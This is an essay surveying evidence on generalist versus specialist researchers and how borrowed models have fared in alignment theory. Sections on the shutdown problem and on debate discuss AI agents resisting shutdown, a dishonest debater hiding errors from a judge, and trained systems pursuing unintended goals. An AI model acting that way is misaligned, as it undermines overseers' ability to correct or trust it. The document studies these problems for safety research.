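In other ways the experiments make recognition too easy. The experimenters wrote a story that closely fitted the problem, presented it shortly beforehand, and knew that the problem had an answer. A theorist may have forgotten the course, and the right model may not be in it. Nobody has followed people for years after light study of many fields to see how often they recognise a model in a research problem that no one has yet stated clearly. The strongest experimental support for breadth so far comes from the science students who saw the same causal patterns in economics,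 but they had trained in a degree programme, which is much more than one light exposure per field.

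## Whether broad researchers do better work than specialists

Because research careers last decades and laboratory sessions only an hour or two, economists and sociologists have looked for the effects of breadth in databases of papers, patents and prizes. These databases cover millions of people working on real problems, but those people chose whether to specialize, and most of the studies judge their work by citation counts.

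The studies also mix up three things: a person who knows several fields, a team that covers several fields even if each member knows only one, and a specialist who changes fields. Wentworth's reading list is a way for one person to learn several fields. His proposal to recruit physicists is partly about changing fields, since a physicist who takes up alignment leaves most of physics behind.

### Unusual combinations and teams

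The best-known evidence for breadth concerns papers rather than researchers. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from every field of science. For each pair of journals in a list, it compared how often papers cited both with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. In 1980, for example, papers cited *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* much less often.

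A paper counted as highly conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in half of all papers. It counted as having an unusual element if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A hit was a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

| | Unusual element | No unusual element |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
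| Less conventional | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

The most successful mix was also rare, appearing in about 7% of papers. Papers had the highest impact when they were more conventional than roughly 85% to 95% of the rest, and a few unusual pairs helped at every level of conventionality. Uzzi and his co-authors mention that Newton's new calculus helped him find his laws of gravitation, but he presented them in accepted geometry.

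Alignment theory has no large body of accepted work to which a theorist could add one unusual idea. A theorist might get a similar mix of the conventional and the unusual by applying standard economics to a new kind of problem, which is roughly what UK AISI is paying Bergemann and Morris to do.

The study's main weakness is that a reference list shows what a paper combines, not what its authors know. A specialist can cite an unfamiliar journal because a colleague recommended it, as Grossmann did for Einstein. Papers with three or more authors had an unusual element 49.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for single-author papers, and were no less conventional overall. Some of the advantage that people credit to broad researchers may therefore come from working in teams.

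Interdisciplinary work isn't always novel. Uzzi and colleagues found that in the 1990s, only about 40% of journal pairs from different disciplines occurred less often than chance would predict. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which overlaps with materials science. Combining it with chemistry or engineering is interdisciplinary but no longer novel.

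Benjamin Jones, an economist and one of Uzzi's co-authors, had already suggested why teams might replace broad individuals. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more, and specialists need more collaborators. His data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in areas with more accumulated knowledge.

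This shows that people specialise more, but not that specialists do better work. Alignment also takes relatively little learning, if newcomers really can get near the frontier in six months to a year. The source fields take much more, so a theorist can't hope to reach the frontier in many of them.

### Changing fields

Jones also worked on the largest study that counts against moving between research areas. In *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far each new piece of work moved from its author's earlier work. They call this shift a pivot. They compared the journals cited in a new paper with those the author had cited before. The score is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally scores 0.5.

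Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* describes a study of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. Impact fell steeply as researchers made larger pivots into new fields. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and it grew over the decades.

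Researchers who pivot may differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues also looked at events that pushed people out of an area or drew them into one. They found the penalty in those cases too, including among scientists who turned to COVID-19. The COVID-19 case is relevant to alignment because nobody had a long record of work on the new disease, but virologists and epidemiologists were close to it, and it is less obvious who is close to alignment theory.

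Part of the explanation is that papers from large pivots made little use of established combinations of earlier work, so they tended to lack the conventional base that Uzzi's study found in most hits. A newcomer may bring an unusual idea without knowing what the field already takes for granted.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) summarises a published evaluation of the study. The evaluator thought the study explored the benefits of pivoting too little, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the penalty. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. A delay in rewards would matter most for a theorist, whose work may take many years to prove useful.

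Citations could also be lower because readers don't know or trust a newcomer. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline in doctoral admissions, before applicants had much of a reputation. A reference from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, so connections matter as well as ability. But the applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This counts against the hope that changing fields is a gamble in which many fail and a few do brilliantly.

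Two other studies seem to find the opposite. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 problems from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after years of work. Companies awarded prizes for 49 of the problems, and solvers were more likely to win the further a problem was from their own field.

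The measure of success was unusually good because the companies judged solutions without knowing who had sent them, and paid only for those that met criteria fixed in advance. An insider's reputation could not help, and success could be measured without waiting for citations.

Still, the solvers chose which problems to attempt. More than 14,000 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. An outsider who had no idea how to solve a problem would usually have given up before submitting, so the outsiders in the final comparison were probably those who had recognised that the problem matched something they knew. Jeppesen and Lakhani thought that any one person's odds were low and that the method worked by reaching many people with different tools, only one of whom needed to recognise the problem.

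The result also does not show that the winners had broad knowledge. A chemist who solves a biologist's problem may know only chemistry. The lesson for alignment may be to describe a problem precisely and show it to as many kinds of specialist as possible. InnoCentive's staff helped companies write two- or three-page problem statements, but each included criteria for success, which alignment theorists can seldom supply.

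*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) comes closest to separating the three kinds of breadth. It covers about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Shi and Evans used a statistical model to predict which topics and journals would appear together the next year, and scored a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both topics and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations.

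They then used three scores to examine where the surprises came from. The first measured how unusual a mix of fields each author had published in, and the second how unusual a mix the team's members brought together. The third measured an "expedition", the distance between the authors' backgrounds and the journal that published the paper. The chance of a hit rose gradually with individual breadth and team breadth, which were closely correlated. It rose faster with the length of the expedition, and papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. A long expedition was associated with more hits even when neither the individual authors nor the team was unusually broad.

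These findings can be reconciled with the pivot penalty because the two studies measure distance differently. Suppose a physicist writes up a method from physics for a biology journal and cites mostly physics. That is a small pivot by Hill's measure but a long expedition by Shi and Evans's. If the physicist instead learns biology and cites mostly biologists, the pivot is large. The results could both be true if researchers do well when they take what they know to a new audience and badly when they try to replace that knowledge.

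Shi and Evans's results may also look more encouraging simply because they leave out failures. The study could count only expeditions that ended in a published paper, and Hill and colleagues found that work from larger pivots was less likely to be published.

### Breadth in one career

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, make a more direct case for breadth in individuals. Their review in *Science* covers 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers in science, sport, music, chess and other fields. People who reached the very highest level had usually done more "multidisciplinary practice" and progressed more slowly in their early years than people just below that level.

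For athletes, practice meant playing other sports, and the world-class ones had on average played two over nine years of childhood and adolescence. For scientists, it meant studying or working in other disciplines, but also other professions, music, art and craftwork. The variables listed for scientists don't specify an age, so an adult hobby could count, and so could a second degree. Neither kind of practice is the same as taking introductory courses in twenty technical subjects.

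One of the datasets compares 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of the country's highest national science award, and another compares 510 laureates with 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences. Across the science data, laureates had done more multidisciplinary practice than the comparison group, by 0.58 standard deviations. If the amount of practice follows a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen laureate would have done more than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 66% of the time. The difference was 0.51 standard deviations in athletics and 0.39 in music.

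These comparisons include only people who had succeeded, which can be misleading. Suppose a scientist can win a national award through either unusual ability or many years of concentrated work. Award winners who did less concentrated work would then tend to have more ability, and might later win more Nobel Prizes for that reason. Güllich and colleagues argue that statistical artefacts such as a restricted range can't explain their results, because specialised practice predicts better performance among young people and worse performance at the top. But this kind of selection could produce that reversal.

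The review also offers three possible explanations, none of which depends mainly on borrowing models. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, may become better at learning, and may face fewer risks, such as exhaustion. If the first explanation is right, the benefit comes from trying several subjects before choosing one, as in Moreno-Bote and colleagues' model, and a student could forget the other subjects afterwards without losing that benefit.

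One dataset in the review covers the adult work of 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors. In it, Lu Liu and colleagues found that "hot streaks", runs of unusually influential work, tended to follow several years of work in varied areas. During the streak, people typically concentrated on one area. This gives some support to varied experience, but the scientists had published in those earlier areas, which takes much more than a first course.

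Other evidence favours specialists. A team at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, studied more than 30,000 biomedical researchers. The ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone. Long live the specialist!* reports that specialisation gave their careers a significant and lasting advantage in impact. This could be true of most researchers even if Nobel laureates are broader than their nearest rivals. The advantage could also come from colleagues rewarding people who have a clear speciality.

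Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, came closer to testing recognition. They studied what happened when Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games, unexpectedly proved useful in research. Among researchers of similar ability, those whose earlier work was more varied were better at taking up knowledge from outside their fields. Matching on ability makes this stronger evidence for breadth than a simple comparison of careers. But people can see colleagues using a Kinect, while an abstract model from another field is much easier to overlook.

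### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), the most informative study on this question, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili proposed that generalists do best in fields that change slowly, where specialists run out of new ways to combine familiar ideas. They expected specialists to do best in fields that change quickly, because specialists can absorb new results sooner.

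Experience can also stop specialists from seeing alternatives. In a 1942 experiment, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs by the same laborious method. Without a warning, nobody noticed a much simpler method for later puzzles, but more than 60% of those told to be careful did. The short warning removed much of the difficulty, as the hint did in the tumour experiments.

The proposal is hard to test by comparing fields, because talented researchers can speed up a field as well as respond to its speed. The collapse of the Soviet Union offered a way around this problem. Soviet mathematicians were stronger in some subfields than others, and their government had kept most of their work from reaching the West. After 1989, many of their results became available at once. For example, Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had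 asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Each had published at least four papers before the collapse. The measure of breadth was

D = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²),

where each s is the share of a person's papers in one of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Specialists had published in a single subfield and so had a D of 0. Generalists were in the top tenth, with a D above 0.290.

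Someone who splits their papers evenly between two subfields has a D of 0.293 and would count as a generalist. The broadest person in the sample had a D of 0.531, equivalent to an even spread over four or five subfields. By Wentworth's standards, nearly all the generalists in this study were specialists in pure mathematics.

The study compared how output changed after 1989, counting each paper as one plus its number of citations. The table combines the main estimates. It shows each group's change relative to its own earlier output, scaled so that generalists in slow areas are at 100.

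| | Slow areas | Fast areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

Specialists fell 22% behind generalists in slow-moving areas and moved about 43% ahead of them in fast-moving ones. The pattern was similar for papers in the top 5% by citations. It also held when the study matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar earlier records. The same was true among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians who could compete for jobs.

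Some of the change came from competition for collaborators, not only from who could understand the new mathematics. In fast areas, specialists gained up to 46% more collaborators relative to generalists, using the change in slow areas as the baseline. Generalists in fast areas had 31% fewer collaborators than generalists in slow areas. A generalist who can't find collaborators will publish less, whatever the quality of their ideas.

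The evidence about fast areas is stronger than the evidence about slow ones. The Soviet collapse is a natural experiment because it suddenly changed the fast areas. The slow areas changed much less, yet specialists lost ground to generalists there, and only after 1989. The proposal explains why generalists should do well in a slow area, but not why their advantage should grow when the pace hardly changes. Perhaps generalists brought in new ideas from the subfields that Soviet work had transformed. Breadth would still be an advantage in that case, but it would depend on having a fast area nearby to borrow from.

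### Whether alignment theory is slow or fast

The researchers quoted in Roberto's *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2018) give mining and oil and gas as examples of slow-moving fields, and quantum computing as an example of a fast-moving one. Artificial intelligence belongs with the fast-moving fields, and so does much experimental alignment research, where a new model can make last year's results out of date.

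Work on the foundations of alignment, by contrast, looks slow by the measure that matters in Teodoridis and colleagues' argument, which is how quickly researchers get new ideas that they can combine with old ones. Wentworth and Lorell counted one major mathematical foothold in the four years after *The Plan*. A new AI model gives theorists more behaviour to explain, but not necessarily a new definition or theorem. Theorists therefore have some reason to look for ideas in other fields.

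The study supports only modest breadth, however. Its generalists did original research in perhaps two to five neighbouring subfields. The closest equivalent may be an alignment theorist who can publish in both learning theory and game theory, rather than one who has taken a course in each of twenty subjects. Specialists might also gain the advantage if AI systems started producing useful results in alignment theory faster than people could read them, because the field would then be moving quickly.

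The comparison may not apply to a preparadigmatic field like alignment theory. Specialists in fast-moving areas benefited because they could tell which Soviet results filled a gap, and because they and the Soviet mathematicians agreed on what counted as a proof. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in a scientific revolution, when the foundations change and specialists' habits may no longer help. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) cites Kuhn's view that revolutions tend to come from outside the dominant groups, and later work suggesting that outsiders benefit from not being bound by a field's conventions. Alignment theory has few firm conventions, so outsiders may gain less from this freedom than they would in a mature science.

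### What citations miss

Nearly all of these studies treat citations as a sign of good work. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes that citations depend on the field and on social and institutional influences, and don't fully capture originality. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes research on Dutch physicists which found that interdisciplinary programmes had fewer citations than programmes at the core of physics. The gap shrank when the researchers used relative measures of impact, so a simple count would have made the interdisciplinary programmes look worse than they were.

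Expert judges and citing researchers can also disagree. Shi and Evans found that papers that won a Nobel Prize combined unusual topics but drew on a less unusual mix of journals than average. They suggest that this is because disciplines award the prizes and undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. Studies could therefore reach different conclusions about breadth depending on whether they measure success by prizes or by citations.

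These problems are worse in a preparadigmatic field. Researchers mostly cite work they can use, and what they can use depends on their frame. If most people in alignment studied the cleaning robot as a control problem, a paper that improved its sensor would get more citations than one that explained what it means to want a clean room. Citation counts would then measure how popular a frame was rather than whether it was right. Reviewers gave *The Field of AI Alignment* opposite scores, which suggests that asking experts wouldn't settle the question either.

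Citations also set a low bar for success. The top 5% of 17.9 million papers is almost 900,000 papers, and very few of them can have given a field a new way of looking at its problems. What makes a paper highly cited may not be what produces the rare idea that alignment theorists hope for. Much of their work also appears on forums that journal databases don't cover, and an eight-year citation count would underrate an idea whose value takes ten years to recognize.

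## What borrowed models have given alignment theory

The history of a single borrowed idea can sometimes show whether it gave researchers a better way of seeing a problem, which citation counts can't show. To judge this, it must be clear what the borrower knew, what the model left out and whether anyone got results with it. Alignment theorists have used at least five sets of borrowed models long enough for a provisional judgement.

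### Subagents, from financial markets

Wentworth once tried to find the utility function of the world's financial markets. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent with one always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Coherence theorems supposedly show that any agent without a utility function must waste resources, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. Nobody can reliably drain money from an efficient market, so the market seemed to have a utility function.

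In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth recalls coming across a result that economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent, which means that even an ideal market may not behave like a single agent. Suppose a group of traders holds 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later holds 150 of each. If the trades in between enriched the traders who like Apple, the group might now give two Google shares for one Apple share. A different history could have left the group with the same shares but a price of one for one. *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* credits the discovery to an exercise Wentworth recommends, taking a theorem and looking for an application unlike any seen before.

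Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) generalises the market to a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose John and David are sharing a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

They swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Every swap they accept raises both men's numbers, so they can never return to a pizza they gave up, and nobody can make money by leading them through a cycle of swaps.

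Yet no single utility function u describes the pair. If one did, they would accept a swap exactly when it raised u. They refuse to go from mushroom to anchovy, so u(anchovy) is no higher than u(mushroom). They refuse to go from anchovy to pepperoni, so u(pepperoni) is no higher than u(anchovy), and therefore no higher than u(mushroom). But they accept a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, which requires u(pepperoni) to be higher than u(mushroom).

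*Why Subagents?* argues that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. It suggests that theorists should often model a mind as several negotiating agents instead of one maximiser, and Wentworth bet that a close look at a human brain would support this.

Four years later he withdrew the claim that such a committee wastes nothing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had convinced him that the members could do better by making contracts, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) set out the argument. Suppose a coin toss decides which offer John and David receive. On heads they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. On tails they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they refuse both offers, and David averages 2 while John averages 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept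 both, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. Either way they get anchovy half the time, but the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

The contract needs adjusting if tails comes up three times as often as heads, because accepting every offer would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. But if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, the chance of anchovy stays at 75% and each man gains 0.25. A committee that can make such deals has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences until a utility function describes it.

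Wentworth's first model covered trades of goods but left out contracts, which are common in real markets. Financial economists already had a related result from 1982, when George Constantinides showed that if traders can insure against every risk, prices behave as though there were a single representative investor, whose preferences depend on how the traders' wealth is divided. A specialist in asset pricing might have spotted the omission quickly. The corrected argument has its own assumptions, including that the members agree about which offers are likely.

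The theorem that Wentworth applied to markets had a gap too. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that a system nobody can drain of resources may still lack a utility function. Closing the gap requires also assuming that the system won't pass up certain gains. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) goes further, arguing that no theorem proves the claim that people in AI safety commonly cite coherence theorems to support.

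Wentworth returned to the subject because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps like John and David's to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. Theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) describes an agent that has preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between futures of different lengths. Such an agent could still work hard at its task, but would not give anything up to run for longer. If its preferences were complete, even a tiny improvement to the longer future could give it a reason to resist shutdown.

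*Why Not Subagents?* is pessimistic about this proposal, because an agent that benefits from filling the gaps in its preferences will tend to fill them. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but he only needs it to be possible. He also changed what an agent does when it lacks a preference. Wentworth's committee keeps what it has, while Thornley's agent chooses at random, partly because some choices have no obvious status quo.

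Others have since examined the mathematics. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind one of Thornley's theorems. One is that an agent plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game between a person and a robot, and requires preferences about the work to be independent of preferences about shutdown.

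Experiments have also tested Thornley's proposal. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes training four language models with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing the same running time. In one test question, a model has a 35% chance of a long run, in which its report would score 9, and a 65% chance of a short run, in which it would score 3. It can raise the chance of the long run to 75% by giving up two points in either case. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but Thornley's agent should refuse, because its score would be lower whichever run occurred.

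The training lowered the share of answers that paid such costs by 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with training on a conventional reward. The team found that the order of the options had partly driven its earlier results, so it reran the experiments and updated the results in October 2026. The experiments measured answers to written questions, and an agent that could really prevent its own shutdown might behave differently.

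The subagents model has a mixed record. Its main claim stood for four years before it was corrected, and the correction then became a serious objection to someone else's safety proposal. Thornley cites Wentworth's work but built his proposal from decision theory, so the subagents model deserves little credit for the experiments.

### Natural abstractions, from the physics of gases

Wentworth was also working on biology. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers information and decides where to swim, but their equations describe only chemical reactions. He wanted a general way to get from a system's small parts to the concepts people use to describe it, and found a good example in statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of molecules.

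A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time almost everything an observer knew about individual molecules is useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. *The Plan − 2025 Update* stresses that this would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas, not the observer.

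The natural abstraction hypothesis, which extends this idea to the rest of the world, is that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because only certain information about any object affects things far away. If this is right, researchers might find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to check or direct what it is trying to do. According to the telephone theorem, Wentworth's first major result, information matters at a great distance only if it is almost perfectly conserved on the way.

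According to *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), the biggest problem with this early mathematics was that it handled approximation badly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a version that can handle approximation in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity in someone's model of the world that they don't observe directly, and it is natural if it meets two conditions, redundancy and mediation. The temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature meets both. It meets redundancy because either of two distant parts of the gas is enough to reveal it. It meets mediation because, once the temperature is known, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other.

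The main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the two parts but may explain them with different latents. Each observer's latent must account for everything the parts have in common. If Alice's latent is the temperature, both parts reveal it, so it is something they have in common. Bob's latent must then be enough to work out the temperature, whatever else it contains.

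The reverse also holds, because Bob could use the complete state of either part as his latent. Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's only if she can work it out from each part alone. So Alice is guaranteed a translation exactly when her latent is natural.

The theorem replaces physical facts about energy and collisions with conditions on probabilities, so it can apply to far more than gases. But few things meet the conditions exactly. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias explains everything the two batches share, but neither batch is enough to determine it exactly. The same side will usually be in the majority in both batches, but this doesn't explain why their exact counts are similar. The theorem therefore also has an approximate form, in which Bob's latent leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's.

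The theorem's other assumptions may be harder to meet in alignment. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same parts, but a person and a far more capable AI system would disagree about a great deal. The theorem allows for disagreement about other things, so it could still apply where they agree, but that may not be where people most need a translation. People also care about things that are less settled than a gas at a uniform temperature.

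In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theory may identify the variables in a law of physics without giving the law that connects them, and that it explains little about how a mind should represent those variables or how a neural network does. They also ask why people explain so many systems with diagrams of boxes and wires. One commenter suggested that this may be a fact about people. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because nobody could follow it.

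Another commenter complained that the theory treats a particular object, such as one tree, too much like a category, such as trees in general. The commenter later found that this distinction was elementary in formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language. If the complaint is right, an introductory course in formal semantics might have helped, which supports studying many fields. The commenter also doubted that concepts such as love and humour would come naturally to an AI with a very different kind of mind.

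Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten full-time workers pursue this line of research. By 2026 the research had given alignment theory a clear definition and a theorem, but not yet a tool for reading an AI system's concepts. It is still the best example of what Wentworth recommends, because it combines physics and information theory in a way that neither field had done for alignment.

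### Debate, from complexity theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. They took the idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Christiano had published research in theoretical computer science before he turned to alignment, so they were borrowing from a field he knew well.

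In the simplest version, one debater claims to know the sum of about a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks for the sums of the first and second halves, which must add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these sums must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debaters then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge looks it up. A debater who lies about the total therefore loses to a competent opponent, even though the judge looks up only one of the million numbers.

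Complexity theorists have a general version of this result. A judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical amount of time. Alignment researchers hoped that people could supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves in the same way.

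The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem with the first assumption. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with an error that neither side could find. The honest debater might know that the conclusion was false without knowing which step to attack. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

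Complexity theorists then tried to repair the model by changing the rules of the game to fit weaker assumptions about the players. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation. In 2025 they proposed another, in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Its guarantee holds only if the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

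Experiments with debate have been fairly encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting a judge answer alone on other kinds of task, and the results were mixed. Both studies used models that people could still largely understand, so they don't test debate on the models it was meant for, which people can't.

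### Singular learning theory and computational mechanics

Specialists brought two other theories into alignment and have kept working on them. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician with a background in algebraic geometry, and researchers at the organisation Timaeus have applied the theory to neural networks.

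The theory matters because many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b, when the right output is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form a cross. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1 and the error is a²b², about 5.6% of all settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error were a² + b², only one setting would be perfect, and about 0.008% would have an error below 0.0001.

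Older statistical methods assume that the error is shaped like a simple bowl near the best setting, as a² + b² is. They measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which gives two for both examples. Watanabe's theory replaces this count with the learning coefficient, which depends on how quickly the share of good settings shrinks as the standard for a good setting rises. A learner that weights every setting by how well it fits the data will favour regions where good settings are plentiful, even if a slightly better setting exists elsewhere.

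The theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers all the settings at once. Engineers instead train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* illustrates the difference with a solution that has 1,000 parts. If the error falls only when all of them are right, gradient descent may wander almost forever. If each group of 50 parts reduces the error by itself, the training time depends mainly on how long it takes to find one such group. The commenter had not worked this out formally, but the difference between the two kinds of learning is real, and knowing which settings are plentiful isn't enough to predict which ones training will reach.

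Researchers have adapted the theory by estimating the learning coefficient near the settings that a network passes through during training. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used these estimates to divide the training of small language models into stages, several of which matched changes in what the models could do. The theory has therefore become useful for measurement, but nobody has shown that it can detect a dangerous goal in a large system. Wentworth and Lorell think that this theory or something like it is probably necessary, but they recommend a video over heavy reading to anyone who only wants the mental picture.

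Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, studies how much an observer must remember about a process to predict it as well as possible. It treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in 2024. Riechers had trained in computational mechanics.

They began with an artificial process that has three hidden states and emits a stream of symbols. An ideal observer keeps track of the probability of each state, and the three probabilities together can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Every new symbol moves the point. Here, all the points an observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The team worked out the fractal first, then trained a small network to predict the next symbol, and found the same pattern in its internal activity.

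This is unusually strong evidence that a borrowed model fits, because the fractal is too intricate to match by accident and the researchers could easily have failed to find it. But they designed the process, so they knew in advance what pattern to look for. Nobody knows the hidden states behind human language, so it is much harder to say what pattern to look for in a large model.

### Evolution and AI training

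The analogy between evolution and AI training is probably the best-known borrowed model, and it came mainly from people outside biology. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who care about sex, food and status, and who now use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) used evolution to illustrate how training that rewards one goal might produce an AI system that pursues another.

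Soares drew a stronger conclusion from human evolution in 2022. Human abilities grew enormously in a short time, but whatever had kept people's behaviour in line with reproduction did not keep pace. He expected AI systems to go through a similar "sharp left turn", after which the methods that had kept them safe would stop working.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the analogy compares the wrong processes, and that AI training is more like a person's learning during their lifetime. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and basic rewards. Each brain then does most of its learning in one lifetime, and most of that knowledge was once lost when the person died. Human abilities took off when culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training changes the network directly, so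 developers already keep its results, and Pope saw no reason to expect the same jump.

Pope's critics accepted some of this but not his conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued that systems might still gain abilities outside their training, for example by building on one another's work. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that Pope's objection fits present methods better than future systems that keep learning on their own. Jacob Cannell questioned the starting point, because there are eight billion people, which is about as many copies of human genes as evolution could be expected to produce.

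The analogy between natural selection and AI training has been useful for suggesting questions. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth notes that both seem to produce systems made of separate modules, and asks what kind of selection would cause this. But people have drawn opposite conclusions about alignment from the same evolutionary history, depending on which part of it they match to AI training, so the analogy is poor evidence for any of those conclusions.

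### A test for a borrowed frame

These histories suggest that a theorist should test a borrowed model by listing the assumptions that make it work in its source field, checking whether each one holds in the new setting, and deriving a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

The first step would have helped with subagents. *Why Subagents?* assumed that members could trade but could not make agreements about future trades. If that assumption had been on a list, somebody would probably have asked whether real committees, markets or minds are limited in this way. For debate, the corresponding assumption was that both sides play perfectly. Debate's designers knew this because complexity theorists state such conditions in their theorems, and from the list they knew where to look for problems.

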